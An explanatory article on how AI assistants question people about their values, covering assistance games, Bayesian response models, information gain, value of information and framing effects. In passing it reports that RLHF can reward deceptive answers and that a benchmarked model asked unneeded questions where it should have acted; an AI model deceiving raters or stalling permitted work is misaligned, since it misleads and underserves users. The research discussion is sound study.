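# How an AI should question people about their values: lessons from elicitation research

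## How an AI learns values by asking, and what elicitation research studies

An AI assistant that acts for a person needs to estimate what that person values, and one way to do that is to ask. Elicitation means drawing out someone's beliefs or preferences in a structured way, so that they can be used in a decision. Statisticians, economists, pollsters and psychologists worked on it for decades before anyone wanted to build it into a machine, and many of their findings concern how easily the question affects the answer.

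Suppose a user asks an assistant to set up the calendar on a new phone. With access to the user's email and location, the calendar service will add bookings automatically and tell them when to leave for the airport. Otherwise, the user has to enter everything by hand. The assistant does not know how much this user minds a company recording their movements. It can choose the setting that suits most people, or interrupt and ask.

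### The assistance game

The usual mathematical model of this situation is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set it out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was their name for the game. A human and a robot (which may be a piece of software) act in the same world and receive the same reward. A reward function determines that reward by giving each outcome a number for how much the human values it, and only the human knows the function. The robot starts with a probability for each function it might be, and learns from what the human does. The robot can serve the human's reward without copying the human's tastes. If it watches someone reach for coffee every morning, it should infer that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

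This robot's payoff depends on something it cannot see, so finding out more raises the payoff it can expect, and nobody has to program curiosity into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example about office supplies in which the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the human's taste. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. A robot that knows nothing about θ does best with the mixed batch, which is worth 50 whatever θ is.

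Now suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6, and makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. By symmetry, seeing two paperclips also leads to an average of 75. If the robot sees one of each, it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. The three cases are equally likely, so the robot averages about 67, which is about 17 more than it would without watching the human first. A robot already certain that θ is 1/2 would gain nothing from watching, because it would make the mixed batch whatever the human did.

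The human also has a reason to be informative. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to the human than one of each item (1.02 against 1.00). But if the human makes two staples, the robot will then make 90 staples, worth about 46, instead of the mixed batch, worth 50. A human who understands the robot therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to get the better batch.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where a robot fails to learn what a person wants by watching them. The robot helps the person build one of two block shapes and interprets each of the person's moves only as work on the task. At one step, the shape the person wants allows only a sideways block, while the other allows a sideways or an upward one. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, even a sideways block leaves its belief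 in the right one below one half, so it completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The robot avoids this problem if it treats the move as a message from someone who knows the robot is watching. A reply to a direct question is already such a message, because its only purpose is to tell the robot something.

### From an answer to a belief

A query is a question an AI asks to learn what a person values. To learn from the answer, the AI needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's values. Using Bayes' rule, the AI then multiplies the probability it previously gave each candidate reward function by the probability that someone with those values would give this answer, and rescales the results to add up to one.

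For a choice between two options, the response model in general use is a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

When the options are equally good, the formula gives 50 per cent, and the probability of choosing A rises towards 100 per cent as A's advantage grows. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the answers are random, and at very large values the person always picks the better option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists and economists use the same family of models. They justify the formula on the grounds that it assumes as little as possible about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best option. They also apply it to behaviour other than answering questions. For example,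 a person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over "carry on", and the robot can learn from that choice too.

In the calendar example, suppose the assistant considers only two types of user. A guarded user is 2 units better off keeping the data on the phone than sharing it, and an easygoing user is 2 units worse off. The assistant starts with a 30 per cent probability that the user is guarded. With β at 1, a guarded user will answer "keep it private" 88 per cent of the time and an easygoing user 12 per cent. If the user gives that answer, the assistant multiplies 0.30 by 0.88 and 0.70 by 0.12, gets 0.264 and 0.084, and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability that the user is guarded to 76 per cent. If the user had answered "share", the probability would have dropped to about 5 per cent.

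Whether the assistant should ask depends on what it would do without an answer. Here it should share the data, because the user is probably easygoing. A "share" reply wouldn't change that decision. A "private" reply, which the assistant expects about 35 per cent of the time, would reverse it and improve the outcome by about 1.04 units on average. The expected benefit of asking is therefore about 0.36 units, and the assistant should ask if the harm from interrupting the user is smaller than that. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on this rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They credit the underlying idea, the value of information, to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961).

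If β is halved to 0.5, so that the user answers more carelessly, the same "private" reply moves the assistant only to 54 per cent. The question is then worth 0.06 units, a sixth of what it was, and the assistant should probably not ask it. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on the quality of the answers. Misjudging that quality also does harm, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly damaging to what a system infers.

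Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider whether the user can correct a wrong guess afterwards. When corrections are easy, their assistant asks fewer questions and relies on the user to correct it. That would work well for calendar colours but badly for location data, because changing the setting later does not bring back what the company has already collected.

### RLHF, and where assistance games stand

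Most people who have used a chatbot have used one trained with a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its outputs or choices between them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe its central idea as letting a human define and refine the objective along the way, whereas older methods fixed it in advance. In the common version, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and then train the system to score well on it. The fitting step uses the same logistic formula, known in this setting as the Bradley-Terry model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this model a useful approximation of human preferences.

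RLHF and assistance games therefore share a response model, but they handle uncertainty differently. RLHF collects its answers during training, mostly from people who will never meet the eventual user, and the finished system doesn't explicitly represent how uncertain it is about the current user. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions, and that annotators who sometimes fall for a bad answer end up rewarding deception. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual reward function, so a misleading answer earns no reward.

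Some evidence supports the complaint about questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support their users' agency, models averaged 24.2 per cent for asking clarifying questions, and 12 of the older models scored under 10. The newest models at the time scored 62 to 81 per cent, so even if RLHF discourages asking, developers can evidently train some of it back in. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes one way to do this, by training assistants with a stated numerical penalty for asking. In 2026, however, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that several reasoning models asked very few questions when their reasoning effort was set above low. The extra effort seemed to go mostly into composing a better answer rather than considering whether a question would help.

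Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student at Berkeley, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that they were never widely adopted and that by 2022 a much cruder form of reward learning had become the default. Chan says this was because the formalism was too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. Solving an assistance game exactly requires planning over every belief the robot might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe that as intractable in general, though they identify a special class of games that can be solved with one step of reasoning.

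The last two years have brought more progress. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had mostly used about ten possible goals. Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, these algorithms achieve at least about 63 per cent of the reward from the best joint strategy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

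The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built is the nearest thing to a working version for language models. On a household cooking benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users. Of the systems described here, only the Minecraft assistant was tested with real people, and nobody's privacy was at stake in the Minecraft houses.

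### Four traditions of asking

The people who have studied questioning longest did so for other purposes, and they fall into roughly four groups.

Expert elicitation turns specialists' judgement into probabilities when data are missing. For example, a health service may have to decide on a cancer drug when the trial has measured how long patients go before the disease gets worse, but not yet how long they live. Oncologists are then asked for their estimates and, just as important, how uncertain they are. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, report that 23 of 25 company submissions relied on expert judgement in one review of cases before NICE, the body that appraises medicines for England's health service. They also collected 16 published guidelines on how to elicit such judgements. The guidelines have a few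 recommendations in common, such as using five to ten experts, piloting the exercise and having experts give their reasons. For almost every other choice, Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, which is a reason for caution about building the guidelines into software.

Decision analysis, the tradition of Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer, is the closest to the assistance game. Its practitioners elicit values as well as probabilities from a person who has a decision to make, often by asking about trade-offs. For example, they might ask how many minutes of typing a week the person would accept to keep their location off a company's servers.

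Survey researchers ask large numbers of people about their opinions. One of their best tools is the split ballot, in which they give two random halves of a sample different versions of a question and compare the results. Psychologists of judgement run similar experiments on smaller groups to find out how people arrive at answers. Two of their terms are especially important for designing queries. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same options in different words. An anchor is a number or suggestion that people see before answering and that shifts their answers towards it.

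That psychological work also produced the idea that is hardest to reconcile with the assistance game, the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering from whatever the question makes prominent. The calendar user will give privacy more weight when asked about "a record of everywhere you go" than when asked about never missing a flight. If the user had no settled view beforehand, neither answer reports a preference that already existed.

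The assistance game assumes that a reward function exists and that the human knows it. Chan calls the second assumption very weird, and gives the example of durian, a fruit that people can hardly know they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the paper Chan was looking back on, modelled a person who learns their own fixed reward by experience. A robot could still help such a person, but a robot that ignored the learning could do worse than no robot at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges the first assumption, distinguishing uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. An assistant that allows only for the first kind of uncertainty will treat an answer made up on the spot as a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity, and may grow more confident with every reply.

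### Beliefs can be scored, values cannot

Much of the best evidence on elicitation comes from questions of fact, because experimenters can check how good the answers are. Bojke and colleagues showed all participants the same results from a simulated medical problem, so the experimenters could calculate what the evidence supported. They then measured how far the centre and spread of each participant's stated distribution were from those of the calculated one. Cooke's classical method, one of the best-known procedures for combining experts' judgements, also relies on checkable answers, giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know.

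Nothing comparable exists for the calendar question. If the user says that privacy is worth ten minutes of typing a week, nobody has a correct number to check that answer against. Simulated studies can obscure this. The cooking assistant has a percentage score only because the benchmark lists each simulated user's preferences, so a program can count how many the finished breakfast satisfied.

This limits what an AI designer can learn from the research. If an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates of a river's length, it is reasonable to worry that it would also shift the price they put on privacy, since answering either question involves reading, remembering and settling on a reply. But an experimenter can determine which way of asking about the river got people closer to the truth, whereas for privacy they can show only that two ways of asking gave different answers. Designers can therefore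 apply findings that the form of a question matters more safely than findings that one form is better.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an early call for researchers on human behaviour to take up this problem. They expected different ways of asking about values to interact differently with human biases and to yield better or worse answers, and they held that only experiments on people could show which ways work better. Their standard for a better answer was what a person would say if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. No one can observe it, and Irving and Askell doubted whether it is well defined for actual humans.

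Their practical advice was to start with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then move towards questions that depend more on values. The proposal concerned debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner, though they thought the need applied to plain questions too. They also pointed to a middle ground between questions with known answers and questions of value. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody can say which applicants deserved a call back, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. The calendar question allows a similar check, since the user's answer should not depend on which setting the assistant mentions first. An answer that changes with the order is clearly a poor guide, but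 a consistent answer is harder to interpret, because a user who taps "allow" on everything will pass the test every time.

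## Choosing which question to ask next

An assistant could ask a user thousands of questions, but the user will tolerate only a few. Active learning is the standard way to choose between them. The system estimates how much it would learn from each candidate question and asks the one with the highest estimate. The estimate relies on the same response model that the system later uses to interpret the answer. If that model describes how people answer incorrectly, the system will pick the wrong questions as well as misinterpret the answers.

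### Scoring a question before anyone has answered it

The assistant starts with a list of candidate questions. For each one, it uses the response model to predict how likely each answer is, both for a user with a given reward function and on average over all the functions the user might have. From these predictions it calculates the expected information gain, which is how far it expects its uncertainty about the user's values to fall:

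expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | values)

H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each answer by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. H(answer) is large when the assistant cannot predict the reply. H(answer | values) is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the user's values, and it is large when the user would be torn between answers or would answer carelessly. The best questions are therefore those whose answers the assistant cannot predict but someone who knew the user's values could.

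The assistant asks the question with the highest score and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then scores the list again, because the answer has changed what it still needs to find out. It stops when no remaining question is worth asking.

Picking one question at a time is a shortcut. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They also prove that picking one at a time, with about 2.3 times as many questions, yields at least 90 per cent as much information as the best possible sequence.

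### A question that looks better than it is

Suppose the calendar assistant thinks a user is equally likely to be guarded or easygoing about privacy, and that each type of user gives the matching answer with probability p. Both answers are then equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit and the information gain is 1 − H(p).

| Answers that fit the user's values | Information gain | Fewest answers that could add up to 0.53 bits |
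|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 2 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 5 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 74 |

Information falls much faster than reliability. A drop from 90 to 80 per cent costs almost half of it.

Suppose the assistant can ask one of two questions. The first is whether the user would rather share their location or type in bookings by hand, and 80 per cent of answers fit the user's values. The second is whether they would prefer the company to store their location for 90 days and share it with partners, or to store it indefinitely and keep it private. The designers assume that 90 per cent of answers to this storage question are reliable, but many users misread it, and the true figure is 70 per cent. The assistant therefore expects 0.53 bits of information from the storage question and 0.28 from the first, so it asks the storage question. That question can provide only 0.12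 bits, less than half of what the first could have provided.

The assistant then trusts the answer too much, becoming 90 per cent confident when only 70 per cent is justified. Seven times in ten, the probability it gives to the user's true type rises from 50 to 90 per cent, but three times in ten it falls to 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the average effect is a loss of about 0.10 bits, so the assistant would have done better not to ask.

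Choosing the question with the highest score makes this mistake more common. If the response model overrates some questions and underrates others, the overrated ones are more likely to score highest, and a longer list of candidates contains more of them.

### Why robots should ask easy questions

Some methods ignore reliability. Volume removal, which was popular in robotics when Bıyık and colleagues wrote, picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most of the space of candidate reward functions. With two options, this is the question whose predicted answers are closest to 50–50. The split can be even because half of the possible users would firmly choose A and the other half would firmly choose B, which is ideal, or because every user would be choosing at random. Volume removal does not distinguish these cases, and it would give all four questions in the table the same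 score.

To illustrate the problem, Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If the speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot trying to halve that range would ask about 4.9 versus 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. The researchers prove that a choice between two identical options is an optimal question by this standard. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because search algorithms tended to settle on other questions before finding that one.

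Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts H(answer | values), the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the person's values were known. This term is largest when the options are equally good, so two identical options score zero. Houlsby and colleagues proposed the formula for preference learning in 2011. Bıyık and colleagues later showed that it leads a robot to ask questions people find easy, and they tested this on people.

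Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. They made 30 forced choices, 15 picked by each method, without knowing which method had picked which. On all three tasks, they rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). On the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the information-gain method had learned (p < 0.05). The researchers had asked everyone to rank the relevant features beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, so the participants' preferences were probably more settled than those of a user whom an assistant interrupts without warning.

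Bıyık and colleagues also considered a third answer, "About Equal". The system treats it as a report that the two options are close in value, which makes it different from "I don't know". As in the calendar example, a user for whom one option is 2 units better would pick the worse one 12 per cent of the time in a forced choice. With the third answer available, and the settings from their simulations, the model predicts that this user would pick the better option 73 per cent of the time, "About Equal" 22 per cent and the worse option only 5 per cent. The simulated users gave fewer wrong answers and the system learned faster, but the human participants were never offered the third answer.

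### What the response model leaves out

In this model, a question is easy if one option is much better than the other. The storage question could be easy by this measure and still confuse people, because unfamiliar terms and options that differ in several ways at once also make a question difficult. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. They tried favouring questions whose options differ mainly in one feature, but only in simulation.

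*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence from a study by Boerstler and colleagues that the reliability of people's answers varies. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons, six of which came up every day. On certain repeated comparisons, between 10 and 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's usual choice, and answers seemed to vary more when participants found the comparison difficult. Many participants also changed how much weight they gave each feature of the patients from session to session.

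Keswani and colleagues then simulated people with these weaknesses and compared active learning with picking questions at random. When the simulated people made more errors on close calls, as the usual model assumes, choosing questions by information gain beat random questioning even at high noise levels. When their weights varied from one question to the next, the information-gain method had little or no advantage. The researchers also simulated people who changed their minds completely partway through. With five features, the information-gain method overtook random questioning within 20 questions of the change. With ten, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes worse, because it was still choosing questions based on answers that no longer held.

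This is a reason to mix in a few questions that do not depend on earlier answers, at least when the user may be forming a view while answering. Those questions will be less informative.

### Asking about priorities instead of outcomes

A question can ask the person to choose between reward functions rather than between two outcomes, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a sample list, and thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the sample list does not reveal the mistake.

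The system therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice likes both less than the $7 flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows how she feels about flying overnight. Her original reward function could not have shown this, because it only identified her favourite.

Complete reward functions are hard to compare when they differ in many ways. In a feature query, the system fixes most of the weights and asks the person to set one or a few, perhaps with sliders that show the effect on the program's behaviour. The calendar assistant, for example, could ask only how strongly to penalise sharing location data. The system uses expected information gain to choose which weights to leave open and what values to give the others. However, the displayed values might influence the person's answer, as other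 suggested numbers do.

In tests on flight shopping and a navigation task, actively chosen questions worked better than random ones, and feature queries worked well even when each covered only one weight. The people were all simulated and answered exactly as reliably as the system assumed, so the storage-question mistake could not occur.

Another approach is to tell the person what the question is about. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a follow-up to the easy-questions work, describes an algorithm from 2020 that starts with a person's demonstrations and then asks preference questions to learn the rest. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add a step that identifies which features the person neglected while demonstrating. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention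 to how close it gets to people. The robot discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected feature, focuses its questions on it, and asks the person to concentrate on it when answering.

In simulation, the better-aimed questions improved the robot's performance by 13 per cent on average after five questions. In a live study with 12 people, in which each answer affected the next question, both the aiming and the explanation significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers had given the participants four objectives to work towards, so the explanation could only help them apply priorities that were already fixed. If an assistant is trying to measure how much a user cares about privacy, telling them to focus on privacy could change the answer.

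Some participants were still uncomfortable with the instruction. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. In some of the simulations, directing attention to a single feature helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers didn't show how to trade that feature off against the rest.

### Whether the answer would change the decision

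Information gain measures how much the assistant learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit, but the recruiter has little use for knowing which drink the candidate prefers. The value of information, which determined whether to ask in the calendar example, measures only how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

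The two measures can disagree even about a question on the right topic. In the original calendar example, after a "share" reply, the assistant put the probability that the user was guarded at about 5 per cent. Another equally reliable question would still provide about 0.11 bits, but it would have no value for this decision, because even a "private" reply would only raise the probability back to 30 per cent, and the assistant would still share the data.

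That calculation covers only the next question. Two "private" replies in a row would raise the probability to 76 per cent and reverse the decision, so a plan to ask two questions is worth about 0.06 units, although one question alone is worth nothing. An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time can therefore stop too early. Calculating the value of information also requires a specific decision, which, as De Lima and Yang point out, an open-ended interview may not have. An assistant that will act for someone for years cannot list the decisions it will face, so information gain is a reasonable substitute in that case.

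The choice of measure also affects the stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and prove that the system should stop exactly when the best remaining question scores below zero. To use this rule, a designer has to express the user's irritation in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert one to the other. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty on one set of simulated users and tested it on another. A designer who uses the value of information instead can at least measure a question's benefit and the interruption in the same units.

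An assistant can sometimes tell that it should not ask a question without estimating any probabilities. If a group is choosing a flat and the same one is best whatever the answer to an open question about their preferences, the assistant can book it without asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,320 puzzles built around this rule. In half of them the right response was to act at once, and in the rest it was to ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 93 per cent of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on puzzles where it should have acted. It got 14 per cent of those puzzles wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others.

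This is the opposite of the complaint that chatbots ask too little. The prompts may explain the difference, since they listed asking among the permitted responses, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use is given no such list. On half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues also required the model to give evidence for its decision in a set format, and Astra's accuracy rose from 93 to 98 per cent. A program worked out the correct responses, and the puzzles involved no real or simulated users.

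### Adaptive questioning in 2026

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict a person's answers after asking only a few questions. It learned which answers tend to go together from 3,956 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. For a new person, the system picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the answers it will need to predict. For example, an answer about religion may also help predict attitudes to immigration. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also distinguishes between asking about whatever is most uncertain and asking about whatever reveals most about the person's other preferences.

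Xu and colleagues tested the system on 848 other respondents. They measured how much a few answers improved its predictions, as a share of the improvement from using all the answers. One question gave 44 per cent of the improvement and two gave 70 per cent. The system stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the expected gain from the first. On average, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94 per cent of the improvement. A standard adaptive test reached 42 per cent at most. The system did less well on a questionnaire about opinions and beliefs about the world, where it used a quarter of the questions to get 63 per cent.

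The system was tested on a survey that real people had already completed, so nobody answered the questions in the order it chose, and a different order can produce different answers. The accuracy score can be checked because it measures how well some survey answers predict others, but it does not show that any of those answers reflected what the person valued.

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built an investment adviser that chooses between different kinds of question. It can ask the user to pick one of two portfolios, to say which of two considerations matters more, or to state a firm rule such as a maximum level of risk. It scores each question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's ranking of the portfolios, because that ranking bears more directly on the decision than the exact weight the user gives each consideration.

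GUIDE also records whether each kind of question has reduced uncertainty, and marks down the kinds that have not. This record can miss overrated questions because it tracks the system's own uncertainty. In the storage example, the assistant's uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits whether the answer is right or wrong, so the question would have a perfect record. To detect the problem, the assistant would need an outside check, such as asking the same thing again later in different words.

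Tiwari and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall in value between the recommended portfolio and the best one in a catalogue of 75. GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.28 after one turn to 0.04 after five, while two earlier systems had regrets of 0.56 and 0.46 after five turns. GUIDE's regret then rose to 0.08 by the fifteenth turn, while a version restricted to choices between pairs finished at 0.03. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of less frequently used types disturbed an estimate that was already good. GUIDE normally stops once its ranking has settled, but the test ran for all 15 turns. A language model played the five investors, each with a fixed set of hidden weights, so GUIDE's questions could not change what they wanted. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

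## Wording the question and choosing the form of answer

Unlike GUIDE's simulated investors, real people may change their answers when the wording changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to combat a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

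Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels like more than a third of saving 600, so people lean towards the certain option. Losing 400 likewise feels like more than two-thirds of losing 600, so they lean towards the gamble.

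The effect has replicated, though it was unusually large in the original students. Its size is usually measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. The 1981 percentages give a d of about 1.2. The Many Labs project's *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which retested 13 psychological findings on 6,344 people, found about 0.6 for this one. In spring 2020, Rachev, Han and colleagues gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found 0.69, with large differences between countries (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 2021). It is unclear whether having seen the problem before reduces the effect. People in the 2020 survey who recognised the problem showed a smaller effect, but *Online panels in social science research* found no detectable difference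 from prior exposure.

Many Labs also confirmed an older finding that matters when designing a permission box. Rugg (1941), in *Experiments in Wording Questions*, found that 62 per cent of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, while 46 per cent would "forbid" them. Other framing results have replicated less well. In 1981, 68 per cent of people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase, compared with 29 per cent for a $125 purchase. The replication in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) found 11 and 7 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

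### Moral judgements and the order of questions

The disease problem is partly a moral question, since the lives at stake belong to other people. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments that described the same moral scenario in positive or negative terms. In experiments where each group saw only one description, the average effect was 0.50. But there were fewer small studies with weak results than expected, which suggests publication bias, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. When opinion is evenly divided, an effect of 0.22 is roughly the difference between 45 and 55 per cent choosing an option. The effect was about as large in scenarios where no lives were at stake, which would include a question about calendar privacy, but only 25 of the estimates came from these.

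The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute both his estimates and his conclusion. Part of the dispute is over how to interpret the gap between groups shown different wordings. The gap measures only the net change, so a 20-point difference does not establish that 80 per cent of people would answer the same way under either wording. The 50-point gap in the disease problem could mean that half of the students would have switched with the wording, or that 94 per cent would have, with 72 per cent switching in the usual direction and 22 per cent in the opposite one. The true figure is probably far lower than 94 per cent, but an experiment that shows each person one version cannot rule it out. Similarly, an assistant cannot tell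 from an average effect whether the wording changed a particular user's answer.

Careful thought did not reduce the effect of wording in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. On problems like the disease problem, 79 per cent of the philosophers gambled when the options mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took much longer to answer but showed the same effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing were no less affected.

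Philosophers did slightly better in Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), which tested five kinds of framing. In one case, a man could make a noise to divert a shark, saving five swimmers but killing a fisherman. Laypeople's answers changed depending on whether the question mentioned the swimmers or the fisherman, while moral philosophers' answers did not change significantly. The disease-type wording affected both groups. Over all five cases, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so asking users to reflect is a weak remedy for framing effects, even when the users are ethicists.

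The order of questions can affect the answers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also judged someone who saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it kills one. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, their average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of killing one person more directly, by pushing him into the boxcar's path or dropping him through a trapdoor. Ratings of the push hardly changed (5.5 when first, 5.2 when second). Participants were also more likely to rate the switch and the push equally bad if they saw the push first (45 per cent) than if they saw the switch first (24 per cent).

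If a calendar assistant asks about a stalker buying location records before it asks about routine sharing with an airline, the user will probably judge the sharing more harshly. This order effect is harder to handle when questioning is adaptive. A pollster can shuffle the questions, but when an assistant chooses each question based on earlier answers, the order differs between users in a way that depends on those answers.

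### What a listener can infer from the wording

Some researchers deny that people who respond to framing are making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, point out that two logically equivalent descriptions may not be "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. For example, people tend to describe things by whatever has increased, so someone who calls a glass half full has probably watched it being filled. Likewise, a patient might reasonably suspect that a doctor who quotes a treatment's survival rate rather than its death rate is recommending it.

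The calendar user could reason in the same way. If the assistant asks "Do you want to protect your location?", the user may infer that it is at risk. A "yes" would then be a sensible response to a perceived warning, but the assistant would record it as a fact about the user's values.

David Mandel (2014) proposed a more specific explanation of the disease problem. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Those readings give them a good reason to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. When Mandel asked people how they had understood such numbers, 64 per cent said "at least" and 30 per cent said "exactly". The framing effect appeared only in the "at least" group.

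If this were the whole explanation, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. In Mandel's own test, the gap between versions fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect. A colleague of theirs had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years, and in the last two of those years 63 per cent of students chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 people, compared with 25 per cent when it was worded as letting 400 die.

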